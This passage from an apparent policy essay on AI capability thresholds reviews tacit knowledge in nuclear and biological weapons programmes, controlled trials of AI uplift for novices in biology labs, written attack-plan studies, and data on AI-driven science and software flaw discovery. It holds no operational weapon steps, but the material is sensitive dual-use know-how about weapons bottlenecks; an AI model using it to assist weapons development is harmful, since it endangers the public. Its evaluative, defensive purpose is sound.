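Part of the evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie writes that the 1942 plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Some leading physicists thought that designing the bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had barely considered.

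Countries that copied the bomb did not save much time. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description in 1945. Soviet scientists then needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated.

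The British case is better evidence of where the knowledge was held, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and Britain therefore had people with direct experience as well as documents. Its project still took longer than the American one and produced a different design. This suggests that a few experienced people were not enough and that much of the knowledge belonged to the organisation as a whole, although Britain also had less money and had lost its access to American help.

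Dennis describes a case within the United States, which opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were trying new kinds of design with new materials, which made failure more likely. Livermore is therefore a poor test of whether documents are enough to copy a weapon, but it is relevant to CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

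The designers had also tried to put their knowledge into computer programs. By the late 1980s they relied on programs with up to a million lines of code, running on the fastest computers in the world. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured result was "pretty good". They insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Experts have an interest in saying so, but their laboratories acted on this belief. According to Dennis, between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the programs rather than a particular weapon.

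Very few people had this judgement. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995, and that the number was falling. Dennis gives a figure of 50 at the height of the Cold War and says an excellent astrophysicist took about ten years to become a good designer. These figures make Anthropic's estimate of a few hundred specialists for novel chemical and biological weapons look plausible in scale, but they come from a different field and cannot confirm it.

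The United States has since kept its tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons alive without nuclear testing. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that US laboratories trained a new generation using supercomputers and smaller experiments, and that senior managers still say confidence in the weapons depends on expert judgement. This is consistent with the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented through the loss of tacit knowledge, because that argument applies only where training stops. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats this loss as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. For a bottleneck threshold, this means an input can become scarcer when experts retire without training successors.

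MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that their findings do not rule out someone willing to take short cuts building a crude device fairly quickly. The designers' rare judgement is essential for the weapons a superpower wants, but may be unnecessary for a much cruder weapon that would still be terrible. Dennis similarly calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper for determined states, because a programme without it fails more often, costs more and takes longer.

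A barrier that only slows people down is hard to judge against a threshold like CB-2, which depends on whether a team could finish the job. Suppose a team without a specialist would need twelve years of trial and error, and a model cuts this to four. The team could in principle have succeeded without the model, but it might have run out of money, lost interest or attracted police attention long before the twelve years were up.

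### Fieldwork on biological weapons

In the 1990s, Western governments worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess such threats, used ideas from the sociology of science to examine those skills in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She found that the skills came from the staff's accumulated experience and concluded that outsiders could not readily obtain them.

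The plant was meant to meet military requirements, so her findings, like the histories of the Soviet programme, may overstate what a less demanding user would need. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Vogel also argues that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are not good enough to assess the threat or to design specific policies. A government that wants to stop knowledge from spreading has to know whether one emigrating scientist can take it abroad or only a whole team can.

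Revill and Jefferson make much the same complaint after studying policy debates. They call tacit knowledge a "slippery" concept that people define in different ways and often leave out of discussions of weapons programmes. They also argue that changes in science and technology, particularly communications technology, have partly eroded some aspects of it. This seems plausible for relational knowledge, since a video can show what a written method omits. However, they do not establish how much of the barrier has gone.

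Their point affects the baseline for measuring uplift. If videos and online forums had already spread some laboratory knowledge before chatbots existed, a model that repeats it provides little uplift over the internet, even if scientists a generation ago could only have learned it from a colleague.

Machines can also reduce the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first only one gifted technician in each laboratory could make work. Manufacturers later built the method into equipment that laboratories can buy. Users still need training, but they learn to operate a machine instead of mastering a craft. What counts as tacit knowledge therefore changes over time, and evidence from the 1970s or 1980s may concern skills that are no longer scarce.

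### The argument over de-skilling

De-skilling means that new technology lets less-trained people do work that once needed specialists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, objects that people have predicted de-skilling for biological weapons with every major innovation since the 1980s. She thinks current assessments overrate written information, define tacit knowledge too narrowly, and look only at the early stages of making a weapon.

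Two recent publications dispute the importance of tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge is routine skill.

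Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit" means. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as tacit only while it is hard to express, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They propose breaking supposedly tacit knowledge into separate abilities and checking whether an AI model can give guidance on each. This is a useful way to design a test, but it cannot prove that the barrier is gone, because it finds only the parts that words can convey, and success may depend on the rest.

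Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this objection. She accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side, but argues that other kinds stay tacit. Individuals have habits they are not aware of. Teams develop communal knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when they split up. An organisation's culture and the way it divides up work also affect the results. Her definition can be too broad, however. If tacit knowledge includes everything about an organisation that helps it succeed, any failed programme must have lacked some, and the claim that tacit knowledge is essential becomes almost impossible to disprove.

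Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who killed eight people in 2011 with a bomb he had built alone. He had no formal scientific training and learned from the internet. They consider his work more complex than the relevant laboratory work in biology. The case shows that a person doesn't always need a teacher or a team for a difficult technical project, but it doesn't show that he managed without tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes describe how he repeatedly ran into unexpected problems and worked out how to solve them, which is how people acquire know-how. His success in chemistry also may not carry over to biology, since Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones. Nor is one success good evidence of how often such people fail, because most of those who give up leave no record.

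The other evidence comes from conversations with three AI models released in 2024. Brent and McKelvey report that the models accurately guided users through a demanding piece of laboratory work with a virus, and conclude that assessments underestimate the risk. Their experiment shows that the models could put the necessary guidance into words, but only controlled trials can show whether a beginner could have acted on it.

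Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a beginner could make a weapon by following AI instructions. The instructions can contain serious errors, which a user without training in the field would not recognise. Even perfect instructions would not provide manual skill or the experience needed to adapt a method to a different laboratory. She gives the example of a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and assigned to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapon until a team of the weapon's designers came to help. Adapting the method to local conditions took another three years.

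Her example is good evidence against relying on fixed instructions. Its implications are less clear for a model that can answer questions about local conditions, as the visiting designers did. Her point about undetected errors also matters less if the model can catch them. But a model still depends on what its user notices and reports, and the plant's staff needed three years of experiments even after talking to the designers.

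*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with university-level training may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than basic competence. An organised group can also pool its skills to act on information in ways a lone individual cannot.

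Jia and colleagues focus on how long laboratory skills take to learn rather than whether they are tacit. They place these skills on a spectrum from routine techniques, which people learn in weeks or months, to expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, which takes years and usually a mentor. They argue that analysts overstate the barrier when they group all these skills under one term. The routine skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international biology competition every year.

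These numbers show that many people can learn the skills when they have teachers and working equipment and don't need to hide. They are weaker evidence about someone who has to learn alone and in secret. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity experts for *Tacit Knowledge*, describes biology as an apprenticeship in which people learn by watching others and by failing repeatedly under supervision. She considers tacit knowledge a real barrier today but not a permanent one, because she expects automated laboratories to gradually take over more of the skill. A reader with laboratory experience commented on the essay that this was exaggerated and that ordinary student training is enough for most such work.

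The two sides disagree less about expert judgement than their titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a legitimate barrier for novices, but they question whether a person needs it to cause serious harm, and suggest that basic skills are enough for the simplest kind of misuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence cannot directly refute this, because it comes mostly from programmes that wanted reliable weapons capable of mass casualties.

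Her best reply is that the stages of a project are hard to integrate. Each stage needs different skills, and a problem at one can ruin the work done before it. She points out that export controls make integration harder, because a covert programme has to buy from several sources and may end up with incompatible equipment. A person could be competent at every technique on SecureBio's spectrum and still fail to combine them. Jia and colleagues could answer that a simpler project has less to integrate. Neither side has direct evidence on the minimum skill needed to cause a catastrophe.

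The SecureBio argument is much weaker for novel weapons. Routine skill is quick to learn because others have documented the methods and the usual mistakes. A team developing something new will meet failures that nobody has described, and Jia and colleagues themselves say that diagnosing those takes years of experience. CB-1 concerns novices using known methods, and the essay seriously challenges the assumption that inexperience will stop them. It does little to weaken CB-2's premise that rare expertise limits novel weapons.

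### Which knowledge, and whose

A threshold that named "tacit knowledge" as the bottleneck would be ambiguous, because the term covers both routine skill and expert judgement. A trained team usually has enough routine skill but may badly lack expert judgement. In that case, under the product rule, a model that perfects the team's routine skill barely raises its chance of success, while a model that improves the team's judgement can raise that chance many times over.

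Whether tacit knowledge is a barrier depends on the actor. Suppose a novice attempts a task that requires only routine skill and has a 0.2 chance of learning enough to do it. A model that raises this chance to 0.8 makes success four times as likely, even though any laboratory technician already has the skill. The threshold therefore has to specify the actor as well as the knowledge. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss the model's effect because the skill is common.

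| Knowledge | Who has it | Whom a substitute would help most | What a developer would have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine skill | Very many graduates and technicians | Novices | Whether beginners learn to do the work, not just describe it |
| Expert judgement | Specialists with years of practice | Trained teams without a specialist | Whether the model can diagnose unfamiliar failures |
| Communal knowledge | Teams that have worked together | New or scattered teams | Whether a new team can complete a long project |

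Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers evaluate access to information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and report the results for each type of user. A single score could hide the fact that a model is excellent at troubleshooting but useless for teaching manual skill, or the reverse.

Anthropic's wording in CB-2 is more precise than "tacit knowledge" because it specifies a well-resourced team and a few hundred world-leading specialists, but it does not specify what the specialists know that the team does not. If it is judgement, a developer can test a model for it by comparing the model's answers with the specialists' on problems that no publication covers. But if part of a specialist's value lies in having worked in a successful team and knowing how to build another, a model could match every answer and still not replace that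 person. A developer could detect this difference only by having a real team use the model throughout a long, harmless project.

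## Controlled trials: what stops novices who have AI help

The longest published trial of AI help in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 novices, each working alone. AI models helped them much less than most experts had predicted. The first explanation was that the novices lacked hands-on skill, but in November 2026 a closer look at their notebooks showed that many had started their experiments with a plan that could not work.

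### Eight weeks at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

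The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together imitate one kind of laboratory work with viruses. The researchers told them what result to aim for but not how to reach it. Their only instruction was laboratory safety training and a four-hour class on using AI models, held before they were divided into groups. They had to choose what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

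Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The most notable was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That gap was wider and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but one significant result among several tasks and two ways of counting is weak evidence.

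The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped participants reach a later step.

The minimum rule predicts more progress without more completions when a model makes the early steps easier but leaves a hard one near the end. A developer with a general-uplift threshold might count the extra progress as significant help, while one who looked only at completions would see no uplift. But a trial with nine completions could easily miss a real effect on completions.

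More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, though Hong and colleagues had expected few novices to manage it. They expected this because the task depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, so some of the know-how that experts call tacit was apparently available in videos.

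### Why nine completions leave the question open

Hong and colleagues made the trial large enough to detect a difference between 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core sequence. Only five people in the internet group completed it, so the result depended on far fewer completions than planned.

If AI doubled the odds of success, the AI group's success rate would be about 12%, or nine or ten people instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting the effect would still have been only 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

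To get a more precise answer, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. In its own account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site says the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

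How much a 1.4-fold gain matters depends on how many stages it applies to. Under the product rule, the same gain at each of three independent stages would multiply success 2.7-fold. The pooled model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The gains may not multiply fully because capable participants tend to pass several tasks while weak ones pass none. The 1.4-fold figure also describes a hypothetical typical task, which may differ from the three in the sequence.

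### How the diagnosis changed

In one of the core tasks, participants had to make a choice that they could work out entirely on a computer, then carry out the plan at the bench. Of the 77 participants in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the right result. On these figures, the models had more or less solved the planning, and the bottleneck was the novices' ability to carry out the plan at the bench.

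Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had asked for several options at once, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore classified people by what they did in their last attempt. By that standard, only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

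The next table compares the two codings for the 60 people who requested materials. The last two rows apply the product rule and assume that people with unworkable plans would have done as well at the bench as those with workable ones.

| | First coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Had a workable plan | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Succeeded, out of those with a workable plan | 12 (21%) | 12 (41%) |
| Overall success | 20% | 20% |
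| Overall success if every plan had been workable | 21% | 41% |
| Overall success if bench work had never failed | 93% | 48% |

Overall success is the same in both columns because the reanalysis only moved failures from one stage to the other, but the consequences for a threshold are very different. Under the first coding, a model that planned perfectly would have raised the success rate by about one percentage point, so a developer could reasonably have ignored improvements in planning. Under the second, the same model would have doubled the success rate.

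The first coding was wrong because it counted requesting the right materials as choosing correctly. Someone who asks for everything that might be right will always appear to have chosen correctly, and the failure then shows up at the next stage, where it looks like clumsiness. Any study that measures one stage too generously will make the next stage look harder than it is. Hong and colleagues had already reported signs of a planning problem. The models often gave wrong answers on this task, and the AI group requested the right materials about as often as the internet group.

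Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a possible maximum, because the people with unworkable plans might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 31 of them would have failed, better planning would have changed nothing and the success rate would have stayed at 20%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people who plan well are likely to be more careful at the bench too. The recoding may also understate the benefit of better planning, because it counts a participant who found a workable plan in the last few days and ran out of time as a failure at the bench.

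Hands-on skill also remained a serious constraint, because 17 of the 29 people with workable plans did not succeed. In the reanalysis, two constraints of roughly similar size replace the one dominant bottleneck, so a threshold tied to either one works badly.

The study also bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge, and Nelly Mak, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote the SecureBio essay that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth. But the counts come from what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time, so they depend little on anyone's view of the dispute.

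Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that these models cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial could therefore find more uplift. It probably would if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but even with correct advice, a novice still has to understand it, follow it and be able to do the bench work.

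By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with that year's models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, says the company's own laboratory trials are in "early stages". The best laboratory evidence on novices therefore concerns models that are more than a year old.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explains the delay in an essay for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it ran. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each release. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, so it would not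 help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Similar models without the bench

A second study from early 2026 gave novices many of the same models but no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four task sets that both had attempted.

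The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. (The ratio of these averages is about 3.4, which differs from the headline figure, perhaps because that figure adjusts for differences between tasks.) The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so the comparison with experts seems to depend largely on them.

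Even so, the results contrast strikingly with those of the laboratory trial, and Chan and colleagues suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But about half of the Active Site participants who requested materials ended up with an unworkable plan for a computer-based part of the work, where AI should have helped most, so the contrast doesn't establish that hands-on skill is the bottleneck. An accuracy of 17% is consistent with that result, because a novice whom AI has made several times better at planning can still be wrong most of the time.

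Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some participants apparently did not ask for the models' best answers or did not trust them when they got them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, so safeguards were not the main obstacle. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to check.

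The user's skill with AI may itself be a bottleneck. Righetti writes in the METR essay that trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, so they may underestimate what the model could do for more practised users. The evidence is mixed. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But heavy use may reflect difficulty as much as skill, since people who are stuck ask more questions.

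None of the published thresholds mentions this bottleneck, and it can ease even if no new model is released, as people get used to the tools and other companies build better ways to use them. A developer who tests a model on inexperienced users at its release could find little uplift, but that finding might no longer hold for the same model a year later.

### Written protocols and attack plans

Most uplift trials end with a written document because writing is quicker and much safer to test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. That trial used groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapon, with or without Claude. RAND compared 15 teams in a 2024 exercise and found no significant difference between plans made with and without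 AI. That exercise used models from summer 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic later ran trials in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for difficult laboratory work with a virus. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, participants using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as a control group with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of increasing capability.

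Opus 4.5 came so close to the line that its result depends heavily on how the control group performed. Its users averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a control average of about 0.34. The implied control average in the Opus 4 trial was about 0.27. The later groups had four days and the earlier ones two, which probably explains the improvement. Opus 4.5's ratio would have been about 2.4 against the earlier control score. That comparison would be unfair because Opus 4.5's users also had the extra time, but it shows how sensitive the ratio is to the control score. If a control group averaged above 0.5, no group using a model could double its score.

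Anthropic's second signal was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, where a critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole protocol. Help with any step can raise the average score, which makes that score much like a general-uplift threshold, whereas the count of critical failures is closer to the minimum rule. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, down from 8.36 with Opus 4.

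A model could cross this line and still rarely produce a protocol that works. If each of the 18 failures had an independent 25% chance of occurring, only about one protocol in 180 would avoid them all. Failures are probably correlated, so the true share would be higher, but the calculation shows why Anthropic calls its two lines highly conservative. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants who used that model in a later trial averaged 4.3 critical failures. That is just under the line if Anthropic kept the same scale, yet no participant produced a complete protocol.

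The largest study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts drafted hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some drafted a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI rated each stage of a plan and the plan as a whole.

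The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met all three conditions. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the criteria when the researchers retested it.

This part of the framework works like a general-uplift threshold, because material uplift on one measure at one stage is enough to meet it. Gupta and colleagues add separate criteria for the quality of the model's instructions and for the chance that the whole plan would succeed, and they conclude that a model provides uplift only if it meets all the criteria. The extra criteria proved useful in biology, where experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as containing instruction of at least expert level,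 but the plans showed no material uplift. In the raters' judgement, expert-level instruction evidently did not supply what the plans lacked.

The requirement that a gain be at least 10% of the scale can miss large gains at a bottleneck, because a bottleneck stage usually starts with a low chance of success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at stage A from 2% to 8%. The gain is only six percentage points, so it is not material, but under the product rule it makes overall success four times as likely. A rise from 50% to 65% at stage B is material but makes overall success only 1.3 times as likely. Anthropic's two-fold line has the opposite bias, since the gain at A would meet it and the gain at B would not. A ratio is the better measure for a single stage, but the difference in percentage points matters more for the whole pathway because expected harm rises in proportion to it.

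Nobody carried out the plans, so the results also depend on the raters' beliefs about bottlenecks, which the study could not test. A rater who thinks a lack of hands-on skill stops almost all novices will give nearly every plan a low chance of success, whether or not AI helped write it.

### Constraints that a trial removes

A trial cannot identify a bottleneck at a stage that the organisers complete for participants. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped and stocked laboratory, safety training, wages and a legitimate reason to be there. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to combine them into one working project. They warn that their results do not show whether participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project on their own.

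Each kind of trial leaves a different part of the pathway unexamined.

| Trial | Participants | What they produced | What the trial could not reveal as a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory results | Access, secrecy, combining the stages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Answers and computer code | All of these, and bench work |
| Anthropic | PhD-level experts | A written protocol | All of these, and bench work |
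| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts | A written plan | Anything the raters misjudged |

The effect of leaving a stage out of a trial depends on whether AI helps with that stage. Suppose a pathway has stages A and B, and a trial starts everyone at B with A already completed. The model raises success at B from 5% to 10%. If real actors get through A only 2% of the time, their overall success rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The trial measures the ratio correctly but greatly overstates the absolute gain, which is 0.1 percentage points rather than 5. If the model also raises success at A from 2% to 4%, overall success reaches 0.4%, four times the original rate, but the trial would still show only a doubling. Success at A is probably also correlated with success at B, so real actors who get through A may do better at B than the average volunteer.

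Other features of the Active Site trial made the work harder than it would be outside a trial. Participants could not ask anyone for help, post on a forum, or study the subject between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The AI group had got further through most of the steps. In a longer trial, that progress might have led to completions, or both groups might have got stuck at the same later step. Righetti writes in the METR essay that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

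Forecasters seem to think that the stages outside the laboratory matter a good deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of the trial found a five-fold uplift. They may have had other constraints in mind, or thought that novices account for only part of the risk.

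Controlled trials leave out the secrecy and bad management that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames for past failures, because no ethics board would approve a trial that reproduced them. Secrecy is the most important omission for the historical argument. A novice's success in a well-run laboratory would therefore not refute her account, nor would a novice's failure confirm it.

The trials also provide little evidence about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's protocol trials come closest because they used trained scientists, but the scientists wrote protocols and did not have to develop anything new. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run. Such teams are difficult to recruit, the work needs stricter oversight, and researchers would have to define success in advance for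 something nobody has done before.

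## Observational data: what happens after one constraint is relaxed

A controlled trial changes one thing and keeps the rest of the work fixed, whereas in ordinary work, people who get faster at one stage also change what they do at the others. There is no data on this for any harm pathway, but there is for scientific research and software security, two fields where AI has sped up parts of the work.

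### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has shifted away from the stages AI has made easier and towards physical testing and checking.

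Some of the new work comes from AI itself. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, points out that in physical fields, checking a model's prediction means running the experiment. In those fields, the shortage of laboratory capacity therefore also limits checking.

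These are self-reports, and the seven-hour average covers only researchers who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If a fifth of the scientists had saved nothing, the average for the whole group would be about 5.6 hours. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It had no comparison group, so a backlog could have grown because a laboratory lost funding or staff. It also did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering, but a backlog of poor ones would not mean that testing had become the bottleneck.

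The first improvement may have raised output even if it created a real backlog. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 hypotheses a year and test 8, and now produces 30 and tests 12. It leaves 18 untested each year instead of 2, but it also tests 50% more than before. The survey can suggest where the next constraint is, but it doesn't measure how much output rose before researchers reached it.

Usage logs avoid some of the problems of relying on people's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. This supports the finding that checking takes effort, but the logs don't record any checking done at the bench. Reading and writing made up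 over half of the average scientist's messages, so much of the help was not with the experiments themselves.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the Anthropic study finds that scientists use AI most for work the model already does well, rather than for the problems they consider hardest. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that a model has removed a bottleneck. A developer who counted hours saved or sessions per user could find large uplift in a field where the hardest stage had barely changed.

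The new constraint may be easing where researchers can check results on a computer. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests AI agents on 93 tasks that involve reproducing published research. Averaged across models, the agents scored about 62% on both modelling and execution but 43% on validation, which includes reproducing a paper's key results. Validation scores improved most between two OpenAI models, from 45.3% with GPT-5.6-sol to 52.8% with GPT-6-Astra, while modelling rose by about three points and execution fell by about two. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and even the better one fully reproduced the research in only 13 of the 93 tasks.

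Published views on laboratory automation are more cautious. Chan and colleagues expect the gap between digital design and physical testing to narrow, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for validation in the short and medium term, even if models get very good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. None of these sources measures how fast the physical constraint is easing, so a developer who relies on that constraint has to keep checking that it still holds.

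### Twice as many flaws, and the same share exploited

Publicly disclosed software flaws are easier to count than hypotheses because designated organisations give each flaw an identifying number. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also gives figures from another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had recorded 97,664 flaws by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

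VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws discovered has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025. KIberblick reports 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 so far.

If attackers' capacity to exploit flaws had been the only limit, then under the minimum rule they would still have exploited about 670 flaws in 2026, and the share exploited would have fallen to about 0.7%. The share held steady instead, which is evidence that discovery still mattered. It doesn't prove that discovery was the bottleneck, because exploitation may have become easier at the same time.

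Some evidence suggests that exploitation has become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures that KIberblick cites. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google's threat researchers conclude that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. They attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers exploiting serious flaws faster, not to a surge in flaws that vendors did not yet know about.

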